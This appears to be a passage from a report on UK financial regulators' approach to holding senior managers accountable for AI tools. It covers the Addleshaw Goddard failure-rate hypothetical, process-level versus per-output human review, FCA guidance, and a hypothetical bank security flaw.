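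There is no separate post for AI, and the regulators told a parliamentary committee that none was needed. According to Addleshaw Goddard, attention in practice is likely to fall on the chief operations officer, who normally answers for technology. But the head of insurance claims, for example, is also responsible for claims that an AI handles, and probably couldn't avoid that responsibility by blaming the IT department.

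It is less clear what steps are reasonable. Addleshaw Goddard imagines a manager who approves an AI tool after good test results, knowing that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly. The tool cuts the average wait for a decision from a month to two days. In 95% of cases customers get the same result as before, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. The firm thinks there are strong arguments that the manager is not personally to blame, but considers the matter arguable.

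The answer should surely depend on what the manager knew. If she expected failures in 0.1% of cases and had no way to detect that the rate was 5%, she accepted a much smaller risk than the one her customers ran. If she knew the rate might be 5% and went ahead because the tool was quick, she accepted that risk and should answer for it. A record of the failure rate she signed for would settle much of the question.

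#### Accountability for the process or for each output

In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reported in May that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, considered keeping overall accountability more important than having a person check each output. According to the article, regulators warned that human oversight of individual outputs is inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI, and firms should instead make somebody responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as they would have done before AI.

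This fits the evidence that reviewers often miss a machine's mistakes, and it fits the bank's flaw, where the output was correct but the process failed. But this doesn't mean that firms can remove the reviewers. In the same month, Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reported that the European Banking Authority was pressing national regulators to make sure bankers adequately oversee the work they hand to AI, including routine back-office tasks. The two positions are compatible if the person responsible for the process decides where human checks are useful and has to defend that choice.

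A manager may be accountable for a process she doesn't understand. The parliamentary committee heard that some senior managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque AI tools, and that worry about personal liability may be deterring firms from using AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026), the Mills Review considered the regime robust where AI supports human decisions, but expected responsibility to become harder to identify as AI acts more independently. The review suggested clearer guidance on what managers have to do.

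In its October examples, the FCA tells senior managers to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas and to seek expert help where they need it. Firms should be able to explain who oversees an AI model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for using it, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), though the guidance creates no new rules. David Rundle, a lawyer at BCLP, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings reveal little about what the regulator expects. In November the FCA reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers when they use AI agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). This means the AI cannot be held accountable, but it does not specify which manager is.

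#### Who answers for the bank's flaw

Suppose none of these arrangements were in place and thieves used the flaw in July to steal £40 million. The bank would have to answer to its customers and regulators, whatever its managers knew. The regulators would then ask what each senior manager could reasonably have done.

The chief operations officer is the most likely to be in trouble, because she was responsible for a rule that let acceptances continue after the facts had changed. She could reply that the rule was sensible and that nobody told her about the connection. The head of payments, who asked for the connection, could reply that security was somebody else's job, but Addleshaw Goddard expects that sort of excuse to fail. The engineer who plugged in the cable followed an approved request, and the company that supplied the AI can show that its score was correct.

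The regulators might conclude that both senior managers fell short, or that each acted reasonably and the gap lay between their responsibilities. In the second case, the bank might pay a fine without any individual having to answer for the loss. If the bank had put the operations chief's name on the rule and made her responsible for checking it against every change to the payment system, she would have had a good reason to ask about the cable in June and a much weaker excuse in July.
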